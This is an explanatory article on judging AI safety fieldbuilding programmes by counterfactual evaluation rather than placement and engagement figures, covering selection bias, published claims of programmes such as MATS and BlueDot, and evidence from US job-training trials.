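# Counterfactual evaluation and engagement metrics in judging AI safety programmes

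## AI safety programmes and the meaning of a net effect

AI safety is a young field of research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand in 2025. Some of that growth came from public interest in AI, and some came from organisations that exist to enlarge the field. These organisations teach newcomers, support junior researchers, prepare people for policy jobs, make podcasts and videos, brief officials and give out grants. Practitioners call this work fieldbuilding or capacity-building.

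It is hard to tell how much of the growth these programmes caused. Someone who joins a safety organisation after finishing a fellowship may have got the job because of the fellowship, or might have joined anyway. Counterfactual evaluation is an attempt to distinguish these cases by estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Engagement metrics are an easier alternative. They measure uptake, contact or satisfaction, and include applications, completions, views, meetings and ratings. Programmes collect them while running, and they record only what happened with the programme in place.

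### What the programmes do, and who pays

Introductory courses aim to change what people know about AI risk and whether they consider working on it. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, according to 80,000 Hours. Research fellowships try to turn people who are already interested into working researchers, usually by giving them a mentor for some months. A leading example is MATS, which began as a part-time project by Stanford students. Policy placements and policy fellowships, such as those of Horizon and IAPS, do the same for people who want jobs in or near government. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations in the field, estimate that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds.

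Talent programmes are courses, fellowships or placement schemes meant to bring people into AI safety work or advance them in it. Outreach, from podcasts to the scenario *AI 2027*, is meant to change what a wide audience believes, and it introduces some of that audience to the subject. Policy briefings are meant to inform officials and thereby influence their decisions. Research grants pay for work that might not otherwise get done, so evaluators should count results or researchers' time.

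A large share of the funding for AI safety programmes comes from the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Asya, a grantmaker there, puts the 2025 grants of its capacity-building team at over $150 million. The team has 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmaking capacity, and now works mostly on AI. Its biggest grantees include MATS, BlueDot, the workspaces Constellation and LISA, the journalism programme Tarbell, FAR.AI's events, many university groups and 80,000 Hours. A separate team at the foundation funds technical safety research, and smaller funders such as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund also make grants. This concentration of funding affects how to read the evidence, because the funder and one of its grantees wrote the two accounts used here, and both openly argue that more people should go into fieldbuilding.

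### From inputs to impact

Evaluators describe how a programme should work as a chain of causes, which they call a theory of change. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, has a simple version with four links. Activities are included among the inputs in this version, but are a separate link in others. The two right-hand columns below apply the chain to AI safety.

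| Link | Meaning | Research fellowship | Policy briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and activities | Resources committed, work done | Grant money, mentors, seminars | Staff time, a written brief, meetings |
| Outputs | What the programme delivers | Fellows who complete, draft papers | Officials met, briefs handed over |
| Outcomes | Early and medium-term results | New skills, a job in AI safety | Better-informed officials, a changed decision |
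| Impact | Long-term results | Less risk from AI | Less risk from AI |

Uptake and contact are outputs. IAPS once received thousands of applications for a single round of its three-month policy fellowship, which is good evidence of demand but not of how the fellowship affected participants. Satisfaction is a participant's reaction to an output and comes just before the outcomes. A fellow can enjoy the whole programme without it changing their career.

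Satisfaction counts as an outcome when a programme aims to satisfy people. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a new chatbot on a government website. User satisfaction is one of the evaluation's two main outcomes because the department wanted to improve users' experience. Few people would fund an AI safety fellowship to improve its participants' experience.

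Placement is further along the chain. The placement rate is the share of a programme's participants later found in relevant work. It fully meets the table's definition of an outcome, but it is still not an effect. Each link leads to the next only under certain assumptions (that the right people take up the offer, that they then behave differently, that the change does some good), so a high count at one link does not establish the next. It also does not establish that the programme produced the count.

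### One fellowship, one hundred fellows

In a hypothetical fellowship with 100 fellows, 70 work in AI safety eighteen months after it starts, a placement rate of 70%. If 50 of the 100 would have been doing such work anyway, the net effect on participants, the outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it, is 20 more people working in AI safety.

Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. Let Y = 1 if a person is in AI safety work at 18 months, and Y = 0 if not. Each person has two possible values of Y, written Y(1) and Y(0), where the number in brackets shows whether they take part in the fellowship. Y(1) is the value if they do, and Y(0) is the value over the same months if they do not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

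Nobody ever sees both values. A fellow reveals Y(1), and their Y(0) belongs to a life they did not lead. So evaluators give up on individuals and work with averages. Let D = 1 for people who took part and D = 0 for people who did not, let E[ ] mean "the average of", and read the upright bar as "among people with". The average effect on participants is then

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1] = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20,

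or 20 percentage points. The first term is the placement rate, which a follow-up survey can supply. The second is the counterfactual, which no survey of jobs can supply, however complete. Anyone who reports the 70 placements as the programme's achievement has in effect set the second term to zero.

The 20 is a net figure in another sense too. Individual effects can be 1, 0 or −1, since a programme can also put people off. 80,000 Hours concedes that fieldbuilding sometimes does this, by giving a bad impression or advice that does not suit the person, though it thinks such cases are much rarer than the good ones. Here are two different histories of the same fellowship:

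| Fellows who would be in AI safety work at 18 months | Nobody put off | Five put off |
|---|---|---|
| With or without the fellowship | 50 | 45 |
| Only with it | 20 | 25 |
| Only without it | 0 | 5 |
| In neither case | 30 | 25 |

Both columns give 70 with the fellowship and 50 without. An estimate of the average effect cannot separate them.

### Selection bias

The fellows' own Y(0) cannot be observed, so the obvious alternative is to compare them with people who never took part. Suppose an evaluator finds 100 such students of similar age, and 30 of them are in AI safety work at the same date (this figure, like the others, is invented). The observed difference is 70% − 30%, or 40 percentage points, which is twice the true effect on participants.

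The extra 20 points come from who the fellows were. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship and get in are keener and better prepared than the average student, and half of them were on their way regardless. To see this in the notation, start with what the evaluator can observe. Participants show their Y(1) and the others show their Y(0), so the observed difference is E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]. Now subtract the participants' missing average, E[Y(0) | D = 1], and add it back:

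observed difference = (E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]) + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The first bracket is the effect on participants, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The second is selection bias, the part of the difference that would exist without the programme, 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The observed difference is the sum of the two. This is arithmetic and requires no assumptions, so it holds for any comparison of participants with non-participants.

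The evaluator needs a better comparison group, meaning people outside the programme whose average Y(0) is close to that of the participants. If places are assigned at random, the two averages differ only by chance, and the second bracket is zero in expectation. A bigger sample would not help, because using ten thousand outsiders instead of a hundred would only make the estimate of 40 more precise.

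Selection bias can also make a programme look less effective than it is. In another of Frontier Economics' hypothetical cases, 300 doctors' practices sign up for a pilot of an AI tool that warns of flare-ups in patients with chronic lung disease. Practices with many severe cases may have been the most likely to volunteer, and their patients need more emergency care with or without the tool. A simple comparison with the other practices would make a useful tool look weak or even harmful. Similarly, if a fellowship deliberately recruited people who were otherwise unlikely to enter the field, its placement rate would understate its effect.

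Comparing fellows with their own past avoids the need to find comparable non-fellows, but it mixes the programme's effect with everything else that changed over the same period. HM Treasury lists broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias as things besides the intervention that can change an outcome. The broader trend is significant in AI safety, which grew from a few dozen people to over a thousand in eight years. Many people joined the field between 2022 and 2025, both with and without a fellowship.

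### What "without the programme" means

Y(0), a person's outcome without the fellowship, is rarely their outcome without any help, because someone whom one programme turns away can apply to another, find a mentor or take a grant. Frontier Economics advises evaluators to describe exactly what the comparison group received, since otherwise nobody can interpret the result. When there are many alternatives, one fellowship can have a small effect even if fellowships as a whole have a large one.

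The net effect also depends on when the outcome is measured. One of the grantmakers Asya quotes says a career grant and a fellowship "jumpstarted my career", but thinks a job in AI governance would probably have come along eventually. For that person, Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0 if the outcome is measured early enough. Some years later both are 1, so the measured effect is zero, even though the field gained the working time in between. Choosing a period other than the 18 months in the example would therefore change the fellowship's net effect.

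A yes-or-no outcome also doesn't show what kind of work people end up doing. Asya gives the example of Marius, the founder of the safety organisation Apollo, who received a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, took a machine learning degree to prepare for safety work, and was already doing safety research on a grant when he joined MATS in early 2023. Any count of MATS placements would include him, but his Y(0) was very likely also 1. The more interesting question is whether he would have founded Apollo without MATS, which a binary Y cannot capture.

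The 20 is a net effect on participants. The net effect for the field may be smaller if participants gain at the expense of people outside the programme (displacement), or larger if the fellows go on to bring in others.

These distinctions help in interpreting the field's own figures. Of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles, a placement rate of about 14%. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of the 1,000 "around 10% more likely" to join the field, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. This estimate rightly subtracts a counterfactual, but the 10% is an unmeasured assumption, chosen to show that even a small effect would be worth having. Averaged over everyone BlueDot reached, 100 careers is an effect of about 1.4 percentage points. A comparison with slightly less eager people could easily show a difference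 that large or larger even if the courses had no effect.

Coefficient Giving's survey evidence has a different gap, which is the lack of a comparison group. Asya reports that in 2023 the team asked 329 people what had most shaped their careers, and 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 25%. These results make it hard to believe the programmes do nothing. But all the respondents were already doing work the funder considered impactful or seemed likely to take it up. The survey therefore left out people who joined a university group and went on to do something else, along with most people who never encountered a programme. Without data on them, the 60% can't be used to estimate a net effect.

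### Process, impact and value for money

Governments have faced the same problem with job training, schooling and health schemes for decades, and their evaluators distinguish three kinds of question. HM Treasury calls them process, impact and value-for-money evaluation in its May 2026 guidance, which replaced the 2020 edition.

A process evaluation looks at how a programme ran, including whether it reached the intended people, what worked well and what those involved thought of it. Engagement metrics belong in this kind of evaluation. For the invented fellowship, it would cover who applied, how many finished and whether the mentors turned up. An impact evaluation looks at what difference the programme made, and the Treasury's list of impact questions includes "What would have happened anyway?" The fellowship's impact was 20 additional people. A value-for-money evaluation then weighs the costs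 against the benefits, generally using the benefits found in the impact evaluation. A funder who divides the fellowship's budget by 70 placements instead of 20 additional people will understate the cost per additional person by a factor of 3.5.

Process evidence is still important. If the fellowship had a net effect of zero, only process evidence could help explain whether the design or the delivery was at fault. It is also available quickly. 80,000 Hours says one attraction of fieldbuilding is that organisers can survey participants and improve the next round. HM Treasury encourages this kind of quick revision, which it calls "Test and Learn", but says it does not replace an evaluation of the whole programme.

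Placement tracking resembles what government project managers call benefits management. They define the changes they want and monitor whether those changes happen, without examining what caused them. HM Treasury's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) assigns the causal questions of attribution and additionality to evaluation. A fellowship that follows up its alumni and publishes the share in safety jobs is doing benefits management, and may be doing it well.

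The supplement by the consultancy Frontier Economics, which the UK government issued in late 2024, covers the use of AI in government and public services, as with the chatbot and the lung-disease tool. Despite what its title may suggest, it does not cover programmes that try to make AI safe, or technical tests of AI models. Its methods still carry over to safety programmes, because Frontier Economics holds that the principles of a sound impact evaluation are the same for AI tools as for any other government programme. Evaluators should consider random assignment first, then comparison groups built by statistical means, and theory-based methods where the setting is complex or the outcomes are hard to predict.

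The lung-disease example is less comparable in scale, with about 13,000 patients in the treated group against 100 fellows in the invented fellowship. Policy briefing is even harder to evaluate because it involves only a few officials, many competing influences and often no credible comparison. For such cases HM Treasury recommends theory-based evaluation, which tests each link in the causal chain against evidence and tries to rule out rival explanations. At best, this can support the claim that a briefing contributed to a decision, but it does not measure the size of the effect precisely.

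HM Treasury accepts light monitoring instead of an impact evaluation for a low-risk, low-priority programme that already has good evidence behind it. In a few very simple cases, it also lets evaluators treat the observed change in an outcome as the programme's impact. Its example is a project that brings water to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, evaluators can attribute the change to the project without a comparison village, provided they are confident that it would not have happened otherwise. For the 100 fellows, evaluators would have to be confident that none would have found a job in AI safety on their own.

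## What the programmes publish

Judging a fellowship's effect with confidence requires evidence on people who did not attend it, and the best-known AI safety programmes publish none. In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes audited the public claims of 17 of them, including MATS, BlueDot, Horizon, AI Safety Camp and the fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The auditor used AI to find and extract the claims, then checked every figure against the live web page.

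| What the auditor looked for | Programmes publishing it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the outcome claims | 2 |
| A cost per outcome that includes all costs | 1 |
| Outcome measures specified before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

No programme reports a comparison group, so the only public estimates of what participants would otherwise have done are the participants' own guesses. Even the placement rates are hard to trust, because a programme that chooses its outcome measure after seeing the results can choose a flattering one, and a survey published without a response rate may cover only the alumni who were glad to answer.

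The 17 entries belong to 14 organisations, so there are slightly fewer independent cases than entries. The auditor counted Kairos and also counted SPAR, Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project, which are all in Kairos's portfolio (Kairos, 2026).

None of the 17 appears to have published a comparison since. The audit prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to release an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a response rate, an adjustment for non-respondents, a full cost per outcome and caveats. ML4Good also settled its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the cohorts ran. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

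### Three placement rates

To interpret a placement rate, even just as an outcome, a reader needs the numerator, the denominator, a definition of relevant work, a follow-up date and some account of the alumni who could not be reached. Those missing alumni can matter a great deal. If only 50 of the 100 fellows in the invented fellowship answer the follow-up survey, and 35 of them have AI safety jobs, the rate is 70% among respondents but could be anywhere from 35% to 85% among all fellows.

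BlueDot Impact claims on its home page that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". Of the five items, the claim includes only the follow-up period. BlueDot does not define an impactful role, and it also teaches biosecurity, so some of these roles may have nothing to do with AI. The figure also excludes people who dropped out. In a job advertisement from around the start of 2025, BlueDot put about 1,000 of its roughly 5,000 trainees (20%) in "high-impact jobs", while figures from 80,000 Hours work out at 14% in full-time AI safety roles. The three percentages seem to count different jobs over different periods, so all of them could be true, but they would not be interchangeable.

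BlueDot has documented an earlier course much better. *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers the 342 people BlueDot Impact offered a place, out of 450 applicants. Staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. They later searched for everyone online, sent a survey in January 2024, and counted 123 working on it roughly full time. That is 36% of those offered a place (BlueDot reports 37%). The denominator includes people who never finished the course, and the online search makes the count less dependent on who answered the survey.

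The increase from 18 to 123 is still a before-and-after comparison, made while the whole field was growing fast. BlueDot itself claims much less than the headline figure. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only that the course got them there sooner or made them more effective. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. Those 20 are just under 6% of the 342. That could be too high, because some of them might have come across AI safety elsewhere, or too low, because many people who want to change careers never do.

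LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme in London, tells applicants that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". It names several employers but gives no numerator, denominator, definition, date or response rate. The wording would cover someone who took a safety job for three months and then left.

The claim's history doesn't inspire much confidence either. In its call for summer 2025, LASR Labs named employers but gave no percentage. The 90% appears in a call with a 10 October deadline, in the call for summer 2026, and in the latest call, for January 2027. The auditor puts LASR's cohorts at 12 to 16 people, so a few careers could shift the rate by several points. The 90% may be a rounded figure that happens to have held steady, or LASR may not have recalculated it. In the October call, LASR also mentioned "many more" alumni who were still working with their supervisors,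 although only a tenth of alumni were left to be in that group. The summer 2025 call has the same phrase without a percentage before it, so it is unclear whether the 90% includes people continuing a project with a supervisor.

LASR also recommends its programme to people who want to join a technical safety team within the next year. One would expect such applicants to have a high placement rate even without the programme.

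Talos Network, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, gives the most complete figure of the three. Between 2022 and 2025, 58 of its 83 alumni (70%) moved into relevant roles. Talos describes these roles once as contributing to "advanced AI policy and safety" and once as contributing to "AI safety", which is narrower. It also arranges six-month paid placements for its top fellows, at a cost of €20,000 each, and does not make clear whether these count among the 58 roles. The figure does not use a common follow-up period, so fellows from 2022 had about three years to find a job, while those from 2025 had months.

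The 83 is also a little puzzling, because about a year earlier Talos Network had reported 66 graduates and an intake of 40 to 50 a year, and it now has an alumni network of "over 100". It may have left out recent graduates who had not had time to find work, which would be reasonable. If there are exactly 100 alumni and 58 of the 83 found work, the overall rate is between 58% and 75%, depending on how many of the other 17 did.

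The definition of a placement can change the reported rate even more than people missing from the data do. MATS followed up the fellows who had stayed on for its spring 2024 extension and found 61% working full time on AI safety within five months. Of the whole group, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were taking a PhD and 6% were at technical safety organisations. These add up to 61%, so they are probably the people MATS counted. Counting only jobs at technical safety organisations would give a rate of 6%.

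Some programmes don't publish a rate. When Kairos announced recently that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, it cited a "shallow retrospective" that had identified around 80 people in full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff then checked each match by hand against what Kairos calls a relatively high bar. This makes 80 a cautious count, since the search will have missed some people. But Kairos doesn't say how many participants it searched for, and its SPAR programme alone now expects to accept more than 500 people in a round. Kairos attributes a large fraction of the 80 careers mainly to its own work, partly because many of these people had been through no other organisation's programme. That makes it less likely that another programme deserves the credit,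 but they might still have entered the field without Kairos.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has twelve testimonials and lists the employers of 27 alumni chosen from more than 200 fellows. Lists like this also go out of date. ERA lists one alumna at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but says in its longer profile of her that she now works at Microsoft.

### An outsider's count

Many alumni list their fellowships on LinkedIn, so outsiders can do some of this tracking. The largest attempt is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, PIBBSS and IAPS. Clay went through the profiles manually and recorded which other fellowships each person had done.

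He found that 139 of the 647, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before this one and 72 had done one after, so at least 13 had done both. Adding up placements across programmes can therefore count the same person twice. For example, there were 13 direct moves between MATS and SPAR. If one of those people now works at a safety organisation, both MATS and Kairos can accurately report the placement.

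The order in which people do fellowships also affects how to read each programme's figures. Among ERA's alumni, 20.2% went on to another fellowship and 9.5% had done one before. Among MATS's alumni, 6.9% went on to another and 15.1% had done one before. ERA therefore seems to send people on to other programmes, and a count of jobs soon after it ends may miss those who are still in training. MATS receives some people whom other programmes have already prepared.

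The dataset leaves out alumni who don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay thinks people are less likely to list less competitive fellowships, in which case the true number of repeat fellows is higher. People who have left AI safety also have less reason to advertise a fellowship in it, which would make alumni as a whole look more committed than they are. Some of the 647 were still taking part in a fellowship at the time.

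These gaps matter most for Clay's preliminary estimate that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement without a formal definition, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. When a reader asked how many alumni were doing capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, Clay's closest figure was the 4.5%, about 30 people, who were at frontier AI companies but not explicitly on a safety team. They may not all be capabilities researchers. Anyone who thinks capabilities work increases the danger from AI would consider it harmful for a programme to lead people into it, but a count of alumni "working in AI" would hide this. The 4.5% figure doesn't show whether the fellowships moved people towards or away from these companies, because some might have joined them earlier without a fellowship.

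### Papers take time

Publications are easier to verify than jobs, but they take longer to appear. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* matched application records with a tracker of alumni papers. It found at least one paper for 31 of 33 fellows in cohort 6.1, but for only 12 of 87 in cohort 9.0 (13 in another of its tables). Taken at face value, the publication rate fell from 94% to 14%.

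Much of the fall occurred because the 9.0 fellows had had about six months to publish, while cohort 6.0 had had about two years. MATS warns that comparing the raw rates confuses the programme's effect with the time fellows have had to publish.

There is a second distortion in the same figures. The cohorts ending in .1 are extensions for fellows who stay on, and MATS files each person under the last cohort they attended. Cohort 6.1 therefore contains people who continued, and 6.0 contains those who left after the main phase. Cohort 9.0 had no separate extension group yet, so its future stayers and leavers are mixed together. Combining the two groups in each round gives a fairer picture:

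| Round | Left after the main phase | Stayed for the extension | Combined share with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9 | 12 of 87 | None yet | 14% |

The 94% has become 76%. The remaining drop to 14% may be entirely due to time, but these counts can't establish that. A better comparison would count only papers published within a fixed period, such as twelve months after finishing, and leave out cohort 9.0 until that period has passed. Citations should also be counted over a fixed period, since they accumulate for years after a paper comes out. The average citation count was 41.7 for cohort 5.0 and 2.2 for cohort 9.0.

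A fixed window would make the cohorts comparable, but it wouldn't measure what MATS contributed. MATS found that in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 the strongest single predictor of later publication was the score reviewers had given to an applicant's existing publication record. The people who published after MATS were disproportionately those who already had a good record, which is an example of the selection bias described earlier.

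### What the records are good for

Records like these are often enough for running a programme. In 2022 BlueDot did not know who was attending its sessions or doing the reading. Facilitators could report attendance on a form, but mostly ignored it. Participants now log in to each session, tick off each reading and give feedback on it. BlueDot uses the feedback to revise the curriculum, and it breaks up groups with low attendance so that the remaining participants have engaged peers. None of this requires a comparison group, because organisers can see there is a problem if most people skip a reading or stop coming after the third week.

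Attendance records also show that a programme was delivered. The 2022 figures show how many people BlueDot offered a place and what they did later, but not how much of the course each person took, so nobody could have used the figures to explain a disappointing result.

Application records can show where a selection process wastes effort. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort of MATS (2026). Around 600 reached the last stage, where they applied to individual mentors, and about 120 received offers, with 63 more on a waiting list. Mentors almost never ranked the applicants who entered this stage with the lowest scores. The analysis therefore recommended a firm cutoff at around the 30th to 40th percentile, which would spare those applicants a round of applications and the mentors the work of reading them.

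The same analysis raised doubts about CodeSignal, an online coding test. In three cohorts, a randomly chosen applicant who got through selection had a 70 to 78% chance of having outscored one who did not. Among those admitted, however, test scores were roughly uncorrelated with mentors' later ratings of their work. The recommendation was to drop the test or give it less weight. This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks, because only admitted fellows receive mentor ratings. The test had helped to choose them, so few had poor scores, which makes it hard to tell whether a poor score matters.

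Demand figures are useful for planning. MATS's applicant pool grew from 878 to 2,210 between cohorts 7.0 and 10.0, according to its *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. At SPAR, applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Kairos thinks many of the new applications are weaker, but that the number of good ones has risen too, and it is automating more of its screening and hiring more staff. Application counts are the right evidence for those decisions, because somebody has to read the applications whatever the programme's net effect is.

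### Evaluations that stay private

The audit covered only what programmes make public, and better evidence may exist in private. A member of MATS's staff replied that Coefficient Giving has carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never released them, and has probably done the same for its other large grantees. On this account, a well-funded programme doesn't publish evaluations because it has already satisfied its funder. AI Safety Camp, the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an external assessment and publish it in full, did so after struggling to raise money.

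The same person doubted that outsiders would do the job better. Programmes ultimately aim to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can observe in the near term, and the available proxies may mislead. People in the field disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models using people's ratings of the models' answers, has been good or bad for safety. Judging whether a fellow's research was worth doing therefore takes knowledge that few professional evaluators have, and many of the people who have it work at Coefficient Giving.

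Critics answered that a grantmaker and an impact evaluator have different jobs. A grantmaker looks for the best available use of the money, and can reasonably fund a programme without finding out what it caused. They also pointed out that few people in AI safety have training in evaluation. And a private report doesn't help an applicant choosing between fellowships, a smaller funder, or another programme that wants to copy what works. One critic accepted that the funder might have a reason for secrecy, since applicants could change what they tell it if they knew how it decides. Another suggested that the funder could at least publish the rough calculations behind its grants of more than $10 million.

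The critics have the better case on the counterfactual. Expertise in AI safety helps in judging how valuable an outcome is, but finding out whether it would have happened anyway requires data on people who did not attend. Coefficient Giving may have such data, but nothing public indicates that it does. Its published survey had no comparison group, and it has remarked that applicants monitor outcomes in widely different ways. Kairos, one of its grantees, also thanks it for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind the $50 million plan, so if Coefficient Giving evaluated that plan, it would partly be evaluating its own advice.

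The two sides partly agree. The MATS staff member agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, and would like to fund an AI safety equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell if that were not an obvious conflict of interest. They also conceded that the counterfactual is "very hard to see" in a simple tally of jobs, papers and new organisations.

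## Engagement measures checked against experiments

Without comparison groups, nobody outside the AI safety programmes can tell how closely their placement rates follow their effects. That relationship can be checked in US job training. For years the federal government rated its training centres on results such as how many trainees found work. Researchers also ran randomised trials in some of the same centres, assigning training places by chance and using those who missed out as the control group. When they compared the ratings with the trial results, good ratings mostly did not go with large effects.

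The trainees were mostly poor people looking for steady work, so they had little in common with the graduates who compete for research fellowships. The measures were closer to those that AI safety programmes publish, and included the share of trainees in work when they left the programme or a few months later.

### Paying training centres by results

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) programme began in 1982 and ran through more than 600 local centres, which offered classroom training, subsidised jobs and help with job search. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains that centres had targets for the share of trainees in work when they left or 13 weeks later, and for the average wage of those with jobs. In some states, a centre that did well could receive as much as 20 to 30% on top of its regular budget.

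Barnow and Smith, two economists who studied these incentives, say the government would ideally measure and reward the increase in earnings that a programme causes, along with service to people who are hard to help. Outcomes are a substitute that managers can get within months, whereas estimating effects takes years, costs far more and starts arguments about method.

The National JTPA Study, a randomised trial covering 16 centres, made a check possible. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and those applicants were then randomly assigned either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that was excluded from it for 18 months. People in the control group could still look for training elsewhere. Surveys followed both groups for about 18 months, and a random subsample for about 30 months.

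A trial can't reveal effects on individuals, so Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts*, sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, benefit receipt, time since their last job and training centre. For each subgroup, they calculated its trainees' scores on the official measures and how much the programme had raised earnings and employment. They scaled up the effects to account for the 41% of men and 37% of women who received an offer but never enrolled. If the measures were good guides, the subgroups with high scores would also have large effects.

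They compared four measures with four effects, separately for women and men, making 32 comparisons. In 25 of them, the measure accounted for less than 5% of the variation in effects. The highest figure was about 12%, but that relationship had the wrong sign. Among women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative. For example, each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage on leaving was associated with a $578 smaller earnings gain over 18 months. The employment measures did somewhat better for men, with seven of eight relationships positive, but only three of those were significant even at the lenient 10% level.

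These results do not prove that the measures were perverse, because most of the individual estimates could easily be zero.

It is safer to read the results as showing no useful relationship. The effect estimates for each subgroup are also imprecise, so even a good measure would explain little of the variation between them. The 16 centres volunteered after many others refused to take part, so Heckman and colleagues call their results only suggestive for JTPA as a whole.

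Critics of the targets had mainly worried about cream skimming, which means choosing the people who will score well over the people who will gain most. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, a later chapter in the same 2011 book, describes the targets as effective in motivating staff to meet short-run standards. But Heckman and colleagues found little sign that cream skimming did much damage. They ranked the treatment and control groups separately by earnings and compared them at each rank, assuming that the programme did not change anyone's rank. For women, the gain was zero in the bottom fifth, around $800 over 18 months from there up to the top tenth, and larger in the top tenth, so it hardly mattered whom a centre chose above the bottom fifth.

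The subgroup results are less consistent. Women on welfare gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women lost about $900, even though welfare recipients generally had worse outcomes. A centre that avoided welfare recipients to protect its score would have turned away the women it helped most. Among men, the easier cases looked like the better choice, since those who already had a job when they applied gained about $2,800 over 18 months and those outside the labour force lost about $2,200. All four estimates have wide margins of error, and the contrast among men was the only significant one in 16 tests, which is about what chance would produce. Caseworkers probably couldn't tell who would benefit either.

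Heckman, Heinrich and Smith also found six similar studies, of which four agreed with them and two were mixed. The result most favourable to the measures came from a scheme that trained welfare recipients as homemakers and home health aides, where every employment and earnings measure rose with the effect on earnings. That scheme gave similar people the same training for one occupation in high demand, whereas JTPA's participants and services varied widely. A high score in JTPA could therefore come from many things besides a large effect.

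### Good centres and good alternatives

Job Corps is a mainly residential training programme that takes in more than 60,000 disadvantaged Americans aged 16 to 24 each year. *Does Job Corps Work* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) reports on a trial that followed 15,400 young people through four years of surveys and nine years of tax records.

Even uptake can overstate what a programme adds. Burghardt and Schochet (2001), in *National Job Corps Study*, report that 92.5% of the young people offered a place took part in some kind of education or training over the next four years, compared with 72.1% of the control group, who found it elsewhere. The programme group averaged 7.3 hours a week and the control group 4.1, so more than half of the programme group's hours would have happened without Job Corps.

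The trial also allowed a check on the ratings of individual centres. Before random assignment, admissions counsellors recorded which centre each applicant would probably attend, so every centre had its own control group of people who were expected to go there. Burghardt and Schochet compared centres that had ranked in the top third with centres that had ranked in the bottom third, in each case for three years running. Each set contained just under a fifth of all centres.

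| Outcome over four years | Top-rated: offered a place | Top-rated: control | Top-rated: effect | Bottom-rated: offered a place | Bottom-rated: control | Bottom-rated: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any education or training | 93.1% | 78.9% | 14.3 | 90.2% | 72.0% | 18.2 |
| School diploma or equivalent | 49.0% | 35.9% | 13.1 | 44.2% | 29.3% | 15.0 |
| Vocational certificate | 40.8% | 19.7% | 21.1 | 30.2% | 11.5% | 18.7 |
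| Ever arrested | 25.5% | 32.2% | −6.7 | 26.9% | 34.7% | −7.8 |
| Weekly earnings in year 4 | $222 | $201 | $21 | $205 | $192 | $13 |

These effects compare everyone offered a place with everyone refused one, including the 27% of the programme group who never enrolled. Because of rounding, some effects differ slightly from the result of subtracting one group's figure from the other's.

Young people assigned to the top-rated centres did better on every measure in the table, but so did their control groups. The top-rated centres led by 10.6 percentage points on vocational certificates, and their control group, who were kept out of the programme, led by 8.2 points. On participation in education or training, the top-rated centres had the higher rate but the smaller effect, so a funder who ranked the two sets of centres by participation would have put them in the wrong order.

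The effect on earnings was $8 a week larger at the top-rated centres, which is the best evidence in the ratings' favour. But the study's significance levels imply a margin of error of at least $26 either way on that difference. Burghardt and Schochet conclude that the ratings did not distinguish well between centres with large and small effects. They call this troubling because low-rated centres could lose money despite having effects as large as the others'. The nine-year follow-up in *Do Job Corps performance measures track program impacts* (2008) also found no association between a centre's rating and its effects.

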